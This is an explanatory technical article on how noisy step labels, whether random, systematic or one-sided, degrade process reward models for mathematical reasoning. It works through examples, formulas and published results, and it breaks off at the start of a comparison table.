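# How Step-Label Noise in Training Data Degrades Process Reward Models

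## What step labels and process reward models are, and how the models are tested

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model, usually an adapted language model, that scores the correctness of each step in a worked solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. Developers use PRMs to locate mistakes in the reasoning of large language models, to choose among several solutions to one problem, and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) makes the same distinction between outcome supervision (feedback on the final result) and process supervision (feedback on every intermediate step).

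Most work on PRMs uses mathematics, because a program can compare a final answer with a reference answer. A program cannot check the intermediate steps of an ordinary written solution this way, so a person or another model has to label them, and some of the labels are wrong.

### Steps, labels and the first error

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*, illustrate their method with a problem about a polynomial p(x) of degree 4 with leading coefficient 1. Three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3, and the task is to find p(0) + p(4). The right answer is 24. An invented solution that goes wrong might run:

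1. Call the fourth root r. Then p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r).
2. So p(0) = (−1)(−2)(−3)(−r) = 6r.
3. And p(4) = 3 · 2 · 1 · (4 − r) = 20 − 6r.
4. The sum is 6r + 20 − 6r = 20.

Each numbered line is a step. A step label marks one step in the training data as correct (1) or wrong (0). Steps 1 and 2 should be labeled 1. Step 3 should be labeled 0, because 6(4 − r) is 24 − 6r.

Formatting partly determines where one step ends and the next begins. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines. Some language models insert blank lines after every short remark and others rarely use them, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to re-divide every solution into logically complete steps before anyone labeled it. The division affects the labels because a step gets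 only one label. If steps 2 and 3 above were merged, the correct value of p(0) and the wrong value of p(4) would share a label of 0.

Step 4 is harder to mark because its addition is valid given the line above it, but its result is false. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in a solution that computes x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so it becomes debatable whether each one is "correct". Researchers therefore aim to find the first error and handle the steps after it by convention.

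Papers differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one labeled 0, so the solution above enters training as 1, 1, 0. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labels each step by whether all the steps so far are correct, so the same solution becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. A label of 1 on step 4 would be wrong under this rule, but deletion leaves step 4 without a label. With deletion, a wrong label can also change which other steps stay in the data. A wrong 0 on step 2 would remove step 3, which contains the real error. A wrong 1 on step 3 would keep step 4, whose label has no clear definition.

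### The training objective

At the end of each step t the PRM outputs a score r_t between 0 and 1, and training compares it with the label y_t. The usual objective is binary cross-entropy, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes for a solution of T steps as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

For a step labelled 1, only the first term remains. With either label, the loss is small when the score is close to the label. Suppose a PRM scores the first three steps of the polynomial solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the labels are 1, 1 and 0. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.357 = 0.685. If the third label is mistakenly changed to 1, the third term becomes −log 0.3 = 1.204 and the total rises to 1.532. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so the wrong label pushes the score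 of step 3, which was correctly low, up towards 1.

Developers place the score in slightly different spots. Zhang and colleagues read it off the last token of each step (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a dedicated marker after every step and read it there. The latter also write the objective in another way, as the likelihood of the position j of the first error:

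$$\log p(j) = \log(1-r_j) + \sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

If the solution has no error, the first term drops out and the sum runs over all steps. When the labels stop at the first error, as in the polynomial solution with j = 3, this formula equals the cross-entropy above with its sign reversed. It also turns step scores into a probability for each possible location of the first error. If the polynomial solution ended after step 3, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would give a 10% chance that the first error is at step 1, 18% at step 2, 50% at step 3, and a 22% chance of no error.

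### Where the labels come from

The earliest step labels came from human annotators. PRM800K, the data set that accompanies *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labels each step good, neutral or bad. Zheng and colleagues counted good and neutral as 1 when they trained a PRM on it, and Wang and colleagues found little difference between using two classes and three. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. They then discarded data from annotators who agreed poorly with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Automatic methods can label hundreds of thousands of solutions, and they exist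 mainly because human annotation is expensive.

Rollout labels replace the annotator with sampling. A language model, called the completer, continues the solution several times from the step in question, and a program checks how many of the continuations reach the known answer. If K continuations end in the answers a_1 to a_K and the right answer is a*, there are two common estimates:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\text{soft}}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,\text{hard}}_t = \max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

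The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. In Wang and colleagues' polynomial example, three continuations from step 1 end in 24, 24 and 20, which gives a soft label of 2/3 and a hard label of 1. For their training data, they used eight continuations per step and the hard label.

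The hard rule is lenient. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step with probability p, eight attempts produce a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.1 that is 57%, so a wrong step from which the completer recovers one time in ten will get a 1 more often than not. A correct step in a problem so hard that the completer finishes it one time in ten will be labeled 0 with probability 43%. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter rules that required more of the eight attempts to succeed, and found that performance fell as the required share rose. Soft labels need no threshold, but with eight samples they are coarse, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 when p is 0.5.

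More samples do not remove every labeling mistake. Suppose a solution to the polynomial problem starts by assuming, without justification, that the fourth root is 4. *ProcessBench* counts unwarranted assumptions as logical errors. Yet the r terms cancel in p(0) + p(4), so the sum is 24 whatever the fourth root is, and every continuation with correct arithmetic reaches that answer. Both estimates therefore come out at or near 1. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, so the label is accurate by their definition but wrong as a label for correctness. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning up rollout labels, describes a PRM trained on such data as estimating the completer's chance of reaching the answer from the current step. Zhang and colleagues call such a model a value model and reserve the name PRM for one that judges the step itself.

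Judge labels come from a language model that reads the solution and answers whether each step is correct. Zhang and colleagues used Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the same 860,000 sample solutions that they had labelled with rollouts. A judge needs no continuations, and it is asked directly whether the step is correct, which is what the label should record. But its accuracy is limited by its mathematical ability, and it will probably miss an error that it cannot recognize each time the error appears. Instead of a written verdict, Gadetsky and colleagues use the probabilities that a model assigns to a "correct" or an "incorrect" mark after each step.

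### Testing error localization

Error localization means identifying the first wrong step of a solution, or saying that there is none. The standard test is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions that twelve language models wrote for problems from four sources of rising difficulty: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution. Three experts read each one, and up to two more did if they disagreed. The benchmark excludes the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may include the hardest problems, so the test is skewed towards errors that experts can agree on.

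To get an answer from a PRM, the tester takes the first step whose score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 correctly place the error at step 3. If training on wrong labels had raised the third score to 0.6, the PRM would have missed the error at that step. An answer of step 4 would also be a failure, since only the exact position counts as correct.

The summary score, ProcessBench F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that are correct throughout. (In most of machine learning "F1" combines precision and recall, which are different quantities.) On the GSM8K part, the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the exact first error in 53.1% of the erroneous solutions and passed 95.3% of the correct ones. The F1 is

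$$\frac{2 \times 53.1 \times 95.3}{53.1 + 95.3} = \frac{10{,}120.9}{148.4} = 68.2$$

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, and a PRM that marked every step correct would score 0 on one, 100 on the other and 0 overall.

Mistakes in the model's scores affect the two accuracies differently. A correct solution passes only if all its steps clear the threshold. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it passes 77% of correct five-step solutions and 66% of correct eight-step ones. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so the same rate of false alarms makes the PRM reject a larger share of their correct solutions.

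### Testing the choice among solutions

Best-of-n reranking tests how useful a PRM is for picking correct solutions. A language model writes n solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the tester checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues used n = 8, with solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven test sets. On average, choosing the most common answer among the eight, without a PRM, was right 66.2% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right 74.7% of the time. A PRM can therefore add at most 8.5 points over choosing the most common answer in this setting, so differences between PRMs are small and hard to detect.

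The best-of-n test also doesn't check how a solution reached its answer. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer and in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with one. Choosing one of these flawed solutions counts as a success in best-of-n, even though a PRM should reject it.

Because a PRM outputs one score per step, the tester needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one score per solution. Common rules take the minimum, the mean, the product or the score of the last step. They can disagree, as three invented solutions to one problem show:

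| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.98, 0.60, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.55 | **0.98** |
| C | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | **0.67** | 0.95 |

A has the highest minimum because it has no especially weak step. B has the highest mean because its four strong steps offset a doubtful one. C has the highest product, largely because it is short and each additional score below 1 makes a product smaller.

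Which rule for combining step scores makes sense depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores from a PRM trained on rollout labels already estimate the chance of a right final answer, so Zhang and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to multiply them or take the lowest, and that the last score is a better summary. Other results are consistent with this. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last-step rule did rather badly for PRMs trained on the human labels of PRM800K and much better for those trained on rollout labels. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) compared ten rules for a model trained on rollout labels. Both the minimum and the sum of log-probabilities, which ranks solutions exactly as the product does, performed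 poorly. A best-of-n result therefore depends on the labels, the model and the rule together, and a change of rule can look like a change in label quality.

### Kinds of label noise

Label noise means step labels that differ from the truth about the step. A missed error is a wrong step with the label "correct"; many papers call it a false positive, because "correct" is the positive class. A false alarm is a correct step with the label "wrong", or a false negative. Two rates describe a set of labels:

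- the miss rate m, the share of wrong steps that carry the label "correct";
- the false alarm rate f, the share of correct steps that carry the label "wrong".

If 200 of 1,000 steps are wrong, with m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the labels contain 60 missed errors and 40 false alarms, so 10% of all labels are wrong. The error rate differs between the two labels. About 7% of the 820 steps labeled "correct" are in fact wrong, while 22% of the 180 steps labeled "wrong" are in fact correct. All three rates also change with the share of wrong steps in the data, even when m and f stay the same.

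Noise is random when the chance of a labeling mistake does not depend on the step's content. Every wrong step then has the same chance m of being labeled correct, and every correct step has the same chance f of being labeled wrong. The two rates may differ. Noise is systematic when mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of step or error. In the example, the 60 missed errors could be scattered over all 200 wrong steps, or they could be all 60 unwarranted assumptions in the data, with every arithmetic slip caught. The miss rate is 0.3 in both cases. When the misses are scattered, the PRM still trains on mostly correct labels for each kind of error, but when they are all unwarranted assumptions, it never trains on an unwarranted assumption labeled "wrong". One-sided noise consists only of missed errors (f = 0) or only of false alarms (m = 0), and it can be random or systematic.

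Researchers disagree about how much step-label noise matters. One view is that random mistakes mostly average out, so a PRM can learn roughly the right scores from a large set of imperfect labels. Another is that the damage comes from wrong steps that are consistently labeled correct, because the PRM learns to score them as correct and more data from the same source does not fix this. A third is that rollout and judge labels measure something other than whether the step is correct, and that developers should correct the labels before they look for a better training loss.

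## The view that random label mistakes mostly average out

According to this view, random label mistakes do limited damage because a PRM with enough data pools the labels of similar steps, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose a training set contains many wrong steps of one kind, such as sign errors made while expanding a bracket, and the labeler marks each one "correct" with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The majority label would be wrong 16% of the time among five such steps, less than 2% of the time among 25, and almost never among several hundred.

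Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, modeled random label mistakes as independent flips and gave an efficient algorithm that learns one important class of logical rules whenever the flip rate is below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the general result: many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random noise, as long as the noise rate is bounded away from one half. If an adversary instead picks which examples to corrupt, no algorithm can get its error much below the noise rate. With 10% of labels wrong, a model can therefore still be nearly perfect if the mistakes are random, but can reach only about 90% accuracy if an adversary chose them.

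### What a PRM learns from uniform noise

Let q be the probability that a step is correct, given everything a PRM could work out from the problem and the solution so far. Under uniform noise, meaning random noise with fixed rates f and m, a step can get the label 1 in two ways. Either it is correct and the labeler gets it right, which has probability (1 − f)q, or it is wrong and the labeler misses the error, which has probability m(1 − q). The total is

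$$P(\text{label}=1) = (1-f)\,q + m\,(1-q) = (1-f-m)\,q + m$$

Cross-entropy training moves the score towards this probability. If a step is labelled 1 with probability p, the expected loss of a score r is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = p. A sufficiently flexible PRM with unlimited data therefore learns r = (1 − f − m)q + m. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the same formula for the more general case where both rates vary between examples.

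With m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the line is r = 0.65q + 0.3. A step that is certainly wrong scores 0.3, a step that is certainly correct scores 0.95, and all other steps fall between them in their true order. The order stays the same as long as f + m is below 1, which keeps the slope 1 − f − m positive. If the sum reaches 1, every step scores m and the labels carry no information. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains that the condition means only that the noisy labels correlate positively with the true ones. A labeler who missed 60% of the wrong steps and rejected 5% of the correct ones would still meet this condition.

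This line leaves the ranking of solutions unchanged when the aggregation rule is the minimum, the mean or the last step, but the product can change it. Take a ten-step solution in which each step has q = 0.99, and a two-step solution with q = 0.9 and q = 0.98. The products of the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88, so the long solution is slightly better. After training on the noisy labels above, the products of the scores are 0.56 and 0.83, which reverses the ranking. Even a certainly correct step now multiplies the product by 0.95, so noise adds to the product rule's preference for short solutions.

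Menon and colleagues show that noise that is not uniform still preserves the order when mistakes are most common on borderline steps and become rarer as steps become clearer, provided that the gap f − m does not grow as q rises. This describes careful human annotators reasonably well, since they mostly make mistakes on hard cases. But if a labeler passes one kind of plainly wrong step nearly every time, the order can no longer hold.

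### Moving the cut-off

Locating errors requires a score cut-off as well as a ranking of the steps. If the two rates are equal, with f = m = η, the line becomes r = (1 − 2η)q + η, so r is 0.5 exactly when q is 0.5. Menon and colleagues prove that the 0.5 cut-off still holds when η differs from step to step, as long as the two rates are equal at each step and below one half. Other cut-offs move, so if η is 0.2, a developer who wants to flag every step with q below 0.8 has to flag scores below 0.68.

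When the rates differ, the 0.5 cut-off moves too. Setting r to 0.5 and solving for q gives

$$q = \frac{0.5-m}{1-f-m} = \frac{0.5-0.3}{1-0.05-0.3} \approx 0.31$$

The PRM now flags a step only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 69%, so it flags errors too late. In the polynomial solution, if step 3 had a 0.4 chance of being correct, the PRM would score it 0.56 and let it pass. If the rates are swapped, so that m = 0.05 and f = 0.3, the PRM flags any step with q below 0.69, including some that are probably correct. With m = 0.6 and f = 0.05, every step scores at least 0.6, so the PRM would never flag an error at the 0.5 cut-off. Its ProcessBench F1 would be 0, even though it ranked all the steps perfectly.

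Recalibrating the cut-off fixes this without retraining. The score that corresponds to q = 0.5 is (1 − f + m)/2, which is 0.625 for m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, so step 3, which scores 0.56, falls below it. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives both the shift and the corrected cut-off for binary classification in general. It builds the correction into training by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently, and its methods passed 88% accuracy on a synthetic data set with 40% of the labels corrupted. Forward correction, another training loss, includes the full linear relation between q and the score in the objective.

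The corrected value depends on m and f, which a developer rarely knows. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) proposes estimating them from the lowest and highest scores. In the example, the lowest score, 0.3, equals m, and the highest, 0.95, equals 1 − f. This works only if the data contain some certainly wrong steps and some certainly correct ones, and if the model's scores are accurate at both ends. Natarajan and colleagues note that developers can skip the estimate and tune a single parameter by cross-validation. For a PRM, a few hundred steps with trusted labels should be enough to choose a cut-off. Comparing PRMs at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 can therefore exaggerate the harm from random missed errors, because choosing a cut-off for each model recovers part of the loss.

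### Why noise costs data

The flatter line means that more labels are needed, whatever the cut-off. The difference in score between a certainly correct and a certainly wrong step shrinks from 1 to 1 − f − m, while the labels scatter at least as much as before. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the difference as large relative to that error takes roughly 1/(1 − f − m)² times as many labels, or about 2.4 times as many for m = 0.3 and f = 0.05.

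The formal results follow the same pattern. The error bound of Natarajan and colleagues contains a term that grows with 1/(1 − f − m) and shrinks as the sample grows. Angluin and Laird gave an upper bound on the number of examples needed when the set of possible rules is finite. A later paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, shows that on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples are enough, where d measures how flexible the class of models is, ε is the target error and Δ is the distance of the noise rate from one half. Going from 20% to 40% noise cuts Δ from 0.3 to 0.1 and multiplies this number by nine. Because these are upper bounds for idealized learners, they show how fast the number of examples grows with noise, but a developer can't use them to decide how many solutions to collect.

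A result by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, locates the cost more precisely. They study PRMs for problems that include images, and for the theory they treat the PRM as a logistic regression on a vector φ, the network's internal representation of a step. The gradient, which tells training how to change the parameters, is then (q − label)φ for one step when the parameters are at their ideal values. Its expected squared size with clean labels is

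$$q(1-q)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

and if each label flips independently with probability η, it becomes

$$\left[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta\right]\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

For a step with q = 0.95, a flip rate of 0.2 more than quadruples the factor in front of ‖φ‖², from 0.0475 to about 0.21. For a step with q = 0.5, the factor stays at 0.25 because random flips leave a 50/50 label at 50/50. Noise therefore affects clear steps most, even though they should be easy to learn from.

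Averaging cancels only part of this increase. With η = 0.2, noisy labels pull the score of a step with q = 0.95 towards 0.77, the value on the flattened line. This consistent pull accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.21, and the rest is scatter that more data can average out.

The formula assumes that label flips are symmetric, independent and occur at a constant rate. Li and colleagues say that in practice the noise depends on the step. This is true of their own training labels, which are hard rollout labels from 16 continuations per step, so a label based on one success is much less reliable than one based on fifteen.

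Their experiments also show that extra data helped one PRM more than another. The full training set has 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million labeled steps. The test, VisualProcessBench, has human labels for each step, and the scores are F1 over steps, not ProcessBench F1. A PRM built on InternVL2.5-8B scored 65.1 after training on the full set and 63.3 after training on a random 5%, compared with 52.3 for the untrained model. A second PRM, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, needed more data, scoring 53.5 with 5%, 64.4 with 25% and 65.6 with the full set.

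Li and colleagues conclude that noisy gradients, not a shortage of data, limit the training. The plateau partly fits the averaging view, in that any effect of random flips is mostly gone after several hundred thousand steps. But twenty times as much data should cut random scatter by a factor of about 4.5, and it improved the first model by less than two points. Most of the remaining errors must have another cause, such as consistently wrong labels, too few examples of wrong steps (only 3.6% of the steps are labeled "wrong") or the limits of the model itself. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

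### Evidence from noisy rewards

The most direct recent test of tolerance to random mistakes uses noisy rewards in reinforcement learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, a verifier ran three unit tests on each program, and the reward was the share of tests passed. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, then scales the difference to get the program's "advantage".

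In the main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed every test result in a group with probability p, so that passes became failures for all 16 programs at once. If A is the list of advantages without noise, a reversed group yields −A, and the average over many groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

The expected reward also follows the line for uniform label noise, where f = m = p. A correct verifier then scored each trained model on 90 held-out problems. Scores were averaged over two evaluations late in training, and each noise rate had three to six training runs.

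| Groups reversed | Share of signal left, 1 − 2p | Mean reward | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs too variable for a useful interval) |

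The loss is small up to 30% noise and then grows quickly. Plesner and colleagues caution that the data do not prove a tolerance threshold, because the intervals include losses of almost three points at 20%. The intervals also measure only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so they don't show how results would vary on new problems. The small penalty for answers without a code block was never noisy, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting. A check on graduate-level science questions found almost no difference between clean training and 30% noise (0.600 against 0.603), but it used only one run for each setting.

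At the same rate, noise did more damage when it reversed individual results than when it affected whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score of Qwen3 8B was 0.891 when whole groups were affected, 0.864 when the noise reversed the results of single programs, and 0.854 when it reversed single tests, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The average reward follows the same line in all three cases, but reversing a single program's results changes its rank within the group, and the scaling step then distorts the comparison. The size of the gap is uncertain because each of the finer patterns had only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models acting as judges. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each result came from a single run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred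 and what kinds of errors they made.

The algebra carries over to PRMs, since random mistakes multiply the useful signal by the same factor in both cases. The tolerance figures do not carry over, because the verifier in the controlled runs made new random mistakes each time a problem came up, so a wrong reward on one pass could be followed by a right one on the next. The labels in a PRM's training set are fixed, so a second pass repeats every mistake. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier. They also left out mathematics, the subject of most PRM research, partly because earlier studies of noise in mathematics had given mixed results.

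### Correlated mistakes, finite data and memorized labels

Real label mistakes tend to cluster within a solution. A judge that misreads the problem may mislabel several steps in a row. If the mistakes in an eight-step solution have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for clustered samples gives the eight labels an effective sample size of about 1.8. A wrong reference answer also corrupts the rollout labels of every solution to that problem. Mistakes of this kind still average out across problems, but the effective sample size is then closer to the number of problems than to the number of steps.

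Deleting all steps after the first 0 creates another dependence, because a false alarm can remove a later, real error. With f = 0.05, an error at step 5 stays in the training set only if the four correct steps before it all keep their labels, which happens 81% of the time. Late errors are therefore underrepresented, even though the noise is uniform.

With limited data, accuracy also falls slowly at first and then steeply as more labels are wrong. Menon and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping some training labels, mostly those of digits that are easy to confuse. Accuracy on clean test labels was 98.7% with 16% of the labels flipped, 94.5% with 30%, 82.6% with 39% and 68.7% with 45%. The curve resembles the one for noisy rewards, although the task and the noise differ. Menon and colleagues also show that a classifier's shortfall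 against the true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2η) times its shortfall against the noisy ones. This factor is 1.7 at η = 0.2 and 5 at η = 0.4, so the same shortfall against the noisy labels can mean a larger one against the true labels as the noise rises.

Memorization is a more serious problem for a large network. The averaging argument assumes that the PRM gives similar steps similar scores. But exactly the same step rarely appears twice, so a network with billions of parameters can learn the label of each training step separately, and it then scores the mislabeled 30% of wrong steps close to 1. In the worst case, it gives each new step the label of the most similar training step and misses 30% of errors, however large the data set is. Taking the majority label of 25 similar steps would reduce that to below 2%.

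When Li and colleagues trained on a random quarter of their data for four passes, performance slipped late in training, and they used a single pass for their other experiments. The decline is consistent with the network memorizing wrong labels, but ordinary overfitting could also explain it, because they did not compare clean and noisy labels in that test. A single pass limits memorization because the network sees each wrong label only once, but it does not protect against systematic noise, where the wrong labels follow a regular pattern.

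## The view that consistently missed errors do lasting harm

Averaging helps only if correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of step. Researchers who worry about systematic noise argue that real labels don't meet this condition, because labelers miss certain errors almost every time.

This objection can be raised against both automatic labeling methods. Labels based on a model's continuations miss errors that the model can recover from, and labels from a judge miss errors that the judge cannot recognize. When a strong Qwen model supplied the continuations, *SCAN* found that labels placing the first error too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved. With a Llama model, these labels were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems.

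### When the miss rate depends on the kind of error

Suppose a labeler misses 10% of the errors in calculations but 80% of unwarranted assumptions, and rejects 5% of correct steps of either kind. Each kind of step then has its own version of the line that links the true probability q to the learned score:

$$r_{\text{calculation}} = 0.85\,q + 0.1, \qquad r_{\text{assumption}} = 0.15\,q + 0.8$$

A calculation with a 75% chance of being correct (q = 0.75) scores 0.74, while a plainly wrong assumption (q = 0) scores 0.80. The wrong assumption outranks every calculation whose chance of being correct is below 82%.

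The overall miss rate does not show this problem. Suppose one wrong step in five is an unwarranted assumption, and the miss rate is 0.8 for those steps and 0.1 for other wrong steps. The overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is lower than the uniform rate of 0.3 that left the ranking of steps intact in the earlier example.

More data does not help, because the score converges to 0.80. Pooling similar steps makes things worse in this case, because the majority label is "correct" for 94% of groups of five wrong assumptions and for more than 99.9% of groups of 25.

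A new cut-off does not help either, because the two kinds of step need different ones. A q of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.525 for calculations and 0.875 for assumptions. At a cut-off of 0.525, the PRM passes every unwarranted assumption. At 0.875, it catches the bad assumptions but also rejects any calculation with less than a 91% chance of being correct. Separate cut-offs would work in principle, but to set them a developer would need trusted labels for each kind of step and would have to know which kinds the labeler tends to miss. By the earlier rule of 1/(1 − f − m)², learning to judge assumptions also takes about 44 times as many labels as it would with clean data, compared with 1.4 times for calculations. If the labeler missed more than 95% of wrong assumptions, the slope would turn negative and wrong assumptions would score higher than correct ones.

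The calculation assumes that the PRM learns about assumptions separately. A PRM might instead generalize from accurately labeled errors, for instance by learning to give low scores to any step that does not follow from earlier ones. It would then score bad assumptions below 0.80, and the labeler's failure to catch them would do less damage. Experiments are needed to measure how far PRMs generalize in this way.

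PRMBench, a test with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, gives some evidence for this view because it sorts errors into categories. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares many PRMs on it, using a score that combines performance on correct and wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues' PRM, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 62.1 on empirical soundness but only 48.6 on redundant steps and 47.8 on circular logic. The labels may explain the difference. Redundant or circular steps probably often received PRM800K's "neutral" mark, which was for correct steps that make no progress and counted as correct in training. The PRM would then have learned to accept them.

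Pala and colleagues trained on the same data but labeled neutral steps as failing their final test, which requires a step to be both free of errors and useful. The score on circular logic rose from 47.8 to 61.3, the largest gain in any category, while the score on redundancy rose only to 51.5. A version of their model that did not separate error detection from the final score reached 66.7 and 58.9 on these two categories and gained at most about 7 points in any other. Consistent labels for one kind of step thus seem to mainly affect how a PRM scores that kind. However, Pala and colleagues also used a language model to sort the wrong steps by error type and trained the PRM to predict those types, so the labels for neutral steps may not explain the whole difference.

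The scores of PRMs trained on rollout labels vary less between categories. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scored between 41 and 50 in eight of the nine categories. Its weakness is general, and there is no evidence in the test results that its labels missed one particular kind of error.

### Too few wrong steps

PRMs can also accept too many wrong steps even when every label is right, because wrong steps are scarce in the training data. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of its solutions are. One wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, and for most of the data, annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so a solution that goes wrong at step 5 adds four correct steps and one wrong one.

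A PRM trained with cross-entropy on these labels would score a step 0.73 if it had no evidence about whether the step was correct. To score below 0.5, the step must have features that are at least 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in correct ones. In the multimodal data of Li and colleagues, where 3.6% of the labels are "wrong", the factor is about 27, which plausible errors rarely reach.

Imbalance alone does not scramble the ranking, so a higher cut-off should repair the part of the problem that comes from the base rate. But scarcity also leaves the PRM with few examples of each kind of error, and a cut-off cannot make up for those. Agrawal and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes the bias worse, and they report the accuracy of five models on the correct and the wrong steps of PRMBench:

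| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |

Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 69% of the wrong steps. Four of the five models err toward accepting steps, but GenPRM errs the other way and rejects almost half of the correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues write that existing models "consistently over-predict correct steps", but GenPRM is an exception in their own table. GenPRM writes out its reasoning before it judges a step, but this does not explain the difference because ThinkPRM does the same.

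The table cannot show that imbalance causes the leniency, because the models differ in their data, base models and training methods. In a more direct test, Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with ordinary cross-entropy on matched pairs of one correct and one wrong step, which balanced the two classes. The share of wrong steps the model accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. Either imbalance explains little of the leniency, or a short retraining could not undo what the model had already learned. A loss that compares the two steps of each pair reduced the share somewhat more, to 61.8%.

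Agrawal and colleagues consider missed errors worse than false alarms, partly because they prove that, for an idealized PRM, missed errors cap the accuracy of best-of-n while false alarms only slow its rise. It is therefore useful to look at the two separately.

### Accuracy on erroneous and on correct solutions

PRMs with similar ProcessBench F1 scores can fail in different ways. *SCAN* reports the two accuracies behind the F1 for PRMs with different label sources, and the table below gives them for the easiest and hardest parts of the benchmark. Each pair lists accuracy on erroneous solutions first, then accuracy on correct ones.

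| PRM | Labels | Training solutions | GSM8K (%) | Omni-MATH (%) |
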